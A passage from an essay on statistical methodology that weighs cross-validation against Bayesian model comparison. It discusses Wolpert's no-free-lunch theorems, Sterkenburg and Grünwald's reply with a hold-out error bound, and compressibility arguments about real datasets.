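This reading also gives probabilities that cross-validation alone does not. If two classifiers disagree on 20 of 1,000 held-out cases and the first is right on 13 of them, the posterior probability that the first has the lower error rate is 92%. The paper on risk prediction uses this idea to report a 75.9% posterior probability that treating patients according to a prediction model is better than both treating everyone and treating no one.

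However, the belief behind these numbers is strange, since it gives no probability to any value that has not yet occurred, so every future case must repeat a past one. If the analyst uses it to judge predictors on the data that trained them, their expected error is just their training error. She would then choose the copying algorithm, with an error of 0, over the averaging algorithm, with an error of 2. Holding data out prevents this, but the belief gives her no reason to do so. She has to base her belief on the held-out cases alone and disregard the training cases, which she has also seen.

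Conditioning on the training cases as well would undo the split. *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (2026) starts from a prior centred on a few of the observations, with a weight equal to their number, and updates it on the rest. The posterior is the Bayesian bootstrap on the full dataset, whichever observations come first. K-fold cross-validation instead uses a different belief for each fold and averages the results, so the objection that no single stated belief leads to the cross-validation score is correct. The score still estimates, from data, the quantity that a Bayesian wants to maximise, but it is not an expectation under a belief.

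### The hidden assumption

A deeper version of that objection is that cross-validation must rely on some unstated belief about the world. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, make this precise. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data. Cross-validation over a fixed list of candidates is itself a learning algorithm, and so is anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the worst held-out score. The two therefore do equally well on this average.

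A small illustration uses Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example of guessing whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. The two candidates are "always tasty" and "never tasty". Cross-validation on three mornings picks whichever was right more often, and anti-cross-validation picks the other. The table gives the chance that cross-validation's choice is right on the fourth morning under two priors.

| First three mornings | All 16 four-day histories equally likely | Share of tasty days uniform between 0 and 1 |
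|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Two against one | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Overall | 1/2 | 7/10 |

Anti-cross-validation is right whenever cross-validation is wrong, so it ties with cross-validation under the first prior and succeeds only 30% of the time under the second. The first prior makes mornings independent, so three tasty breakfasts give no information about the fourth. Under the second, mornings resemble each other, so earlier breakfasts help predict later ones.

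Wolpert uses the uniform prior as a tool, without claiming that it is true. He argues that, loosely speaking, as many priors favour anti-cross-validation as favour cross-validation, so saying that the real world is not uniform does not support either method unless one also says how it differs. He finds it remarkable that scientists argue about almost every other prior while "nobody debates" the one implicit in testing on fresh data. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, also rejects a uniform prior over frequencies like the one in the last column, saying that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it.

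The theorems apply to explicitly Bayesian methods too. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a uniform prior over all functions gives a posterior that is uniform over the functions that fit the data, so conditioning on the data gives no information about unseen cases. Wolpert makes the same objection to using Bayes factors as an Occam's razor. Bayesians differ in that they state their assumption at the start, as a prior.

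Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform prior amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert owes a reason for putting any prior on learning problems. They also argue that cross-validation should not have to justify itself on data alone. It takes two inputs, the data and a list of candidates, and the list carries the assumptions. Relative to that list it has a guarantee much like the earlier hold-out bound. If the analyst trains $m$ classifiers on half of $n$ independent observations and selects on the other half, the expected error rate is at most

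$$\min_k \mathcal E_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal E_k$ is the expected error rate of classifier $k$. For anti-cross-validation, the same proof shows that the error is at least the worst classifier's minus the same margin. With 20 candidates and 1,000 observations, the margin is 0.055. Anti-cross-validation can then beat cross-validation by at most 0.11, and only when all the candidates are within 0.11 of each other. Cross-validation can win by far more.

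The two methods can still tie on average because the candidates hardly ever differ noticeably in error rate under the uniform prior. Suppose each case has 40 yes-or-no features, and a fair coin toss determines the label of each possible combination. Any fixed classifier then typically has an error rate within about one in a million of 50%. The best and worst candidates both do about as well as guessing, so it hardly matters which one the analyst picks.

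Wolpert's other defence is that such guarantees include cases the algorithm has already seen, while his theorems cover only new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this matters little in large problems. With 40 binary features, all combinations equally likely, and a million observations, the error rates on all cases and on new cases differ by less than one in a million on average.

Their guarantee does not justify the list of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and say the remaining question is David Hume's problem of why past experience should be a guide to the future. Like the earlier bounds, the guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones.

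Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give an empirical reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Fewer than one in 500,000 datasets drawn uniformly can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Real datasets compress far more than that, so they did not come from a uniform distribution. They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns outside the domains they were built for. When they rearranged tables of data on topics such as clicks and airline delays into images, a network designed for vision still predicted the labels well.

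They then consider choosing among 100 million models with a validation set of 20,000 cases. They report that the gap between validation and test error is less than 3.4 percentage points with probability above 99%, though the formula they cite gives 2.4. This calculation assumes only that the cases are independent, so it would also hold for incompressible labels. Compressibility matters instead because it makes it likely that some of the models are good.

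This specifies a way in which the world is not uniform, as Wolpert asked. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) likewise proposes a preference for short descriptions in place of the uniform prior. This preference does not solve Hume's problem, because the evidence that data are compressible comes from past data. But a Bayesian has the same problem with any prior she bases on experience, so cross-validation's hidden assumption gives her no special reason to reject it.

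### Rival, approximation or check

Some researchers present cross-validation as a rival to Bayesian methods. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) calls it the only non-parametric way to test whether a model generalises, and objects that model evidence becomes useless if the modelling assumptions are wrong. That worry is reasonable in the M-open case. But the paper goes too far in calling tests on independent observations "assumption-free", since the test cases must resemble future ones. The contrast also depends partly on how cross-validation is used, because an analyst can cross-validate Bayesian models using their posterior predictions.

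Bernardo and Smith's argument treats cross-validation as an approximation to a Bayesian decision. On this view, it is a fallback for someone who has a utility and a list of candidates but no believable model of the data. It estimates the right quantity, and its error comes from using a finite sample in place of a belief. An analyst who has a believable model should use that instead. In the coin example, where such a model was available, leave-one-out exaggerated the fair coin's advantage about twelvefold.

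Vehtari and colleagues also use cross-validation to check models, even when they are not choosing between them. They recommend plotting the difference between two models' leave-one-out scores for each observation, to see where one model does worse and whether the differences follow a pattern in time or space. They also suggest investigating any observation with a Pareto-$k$ above 0.7, because removing it changes the model's predictions greatly.

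Conditioning alone cannot show that all the candidates are bad, because it only redistributes probability among them. After the 100 tosses, the posterior odds were 150,000 to 1 in favour of forecaster B, yet B's log score averaged −0.87 per toss, worse than the −0.69 from always saying 50%. Comparing both forecasters' scores with that baseline shows that both were bad, which the posterior odds did not reveal.
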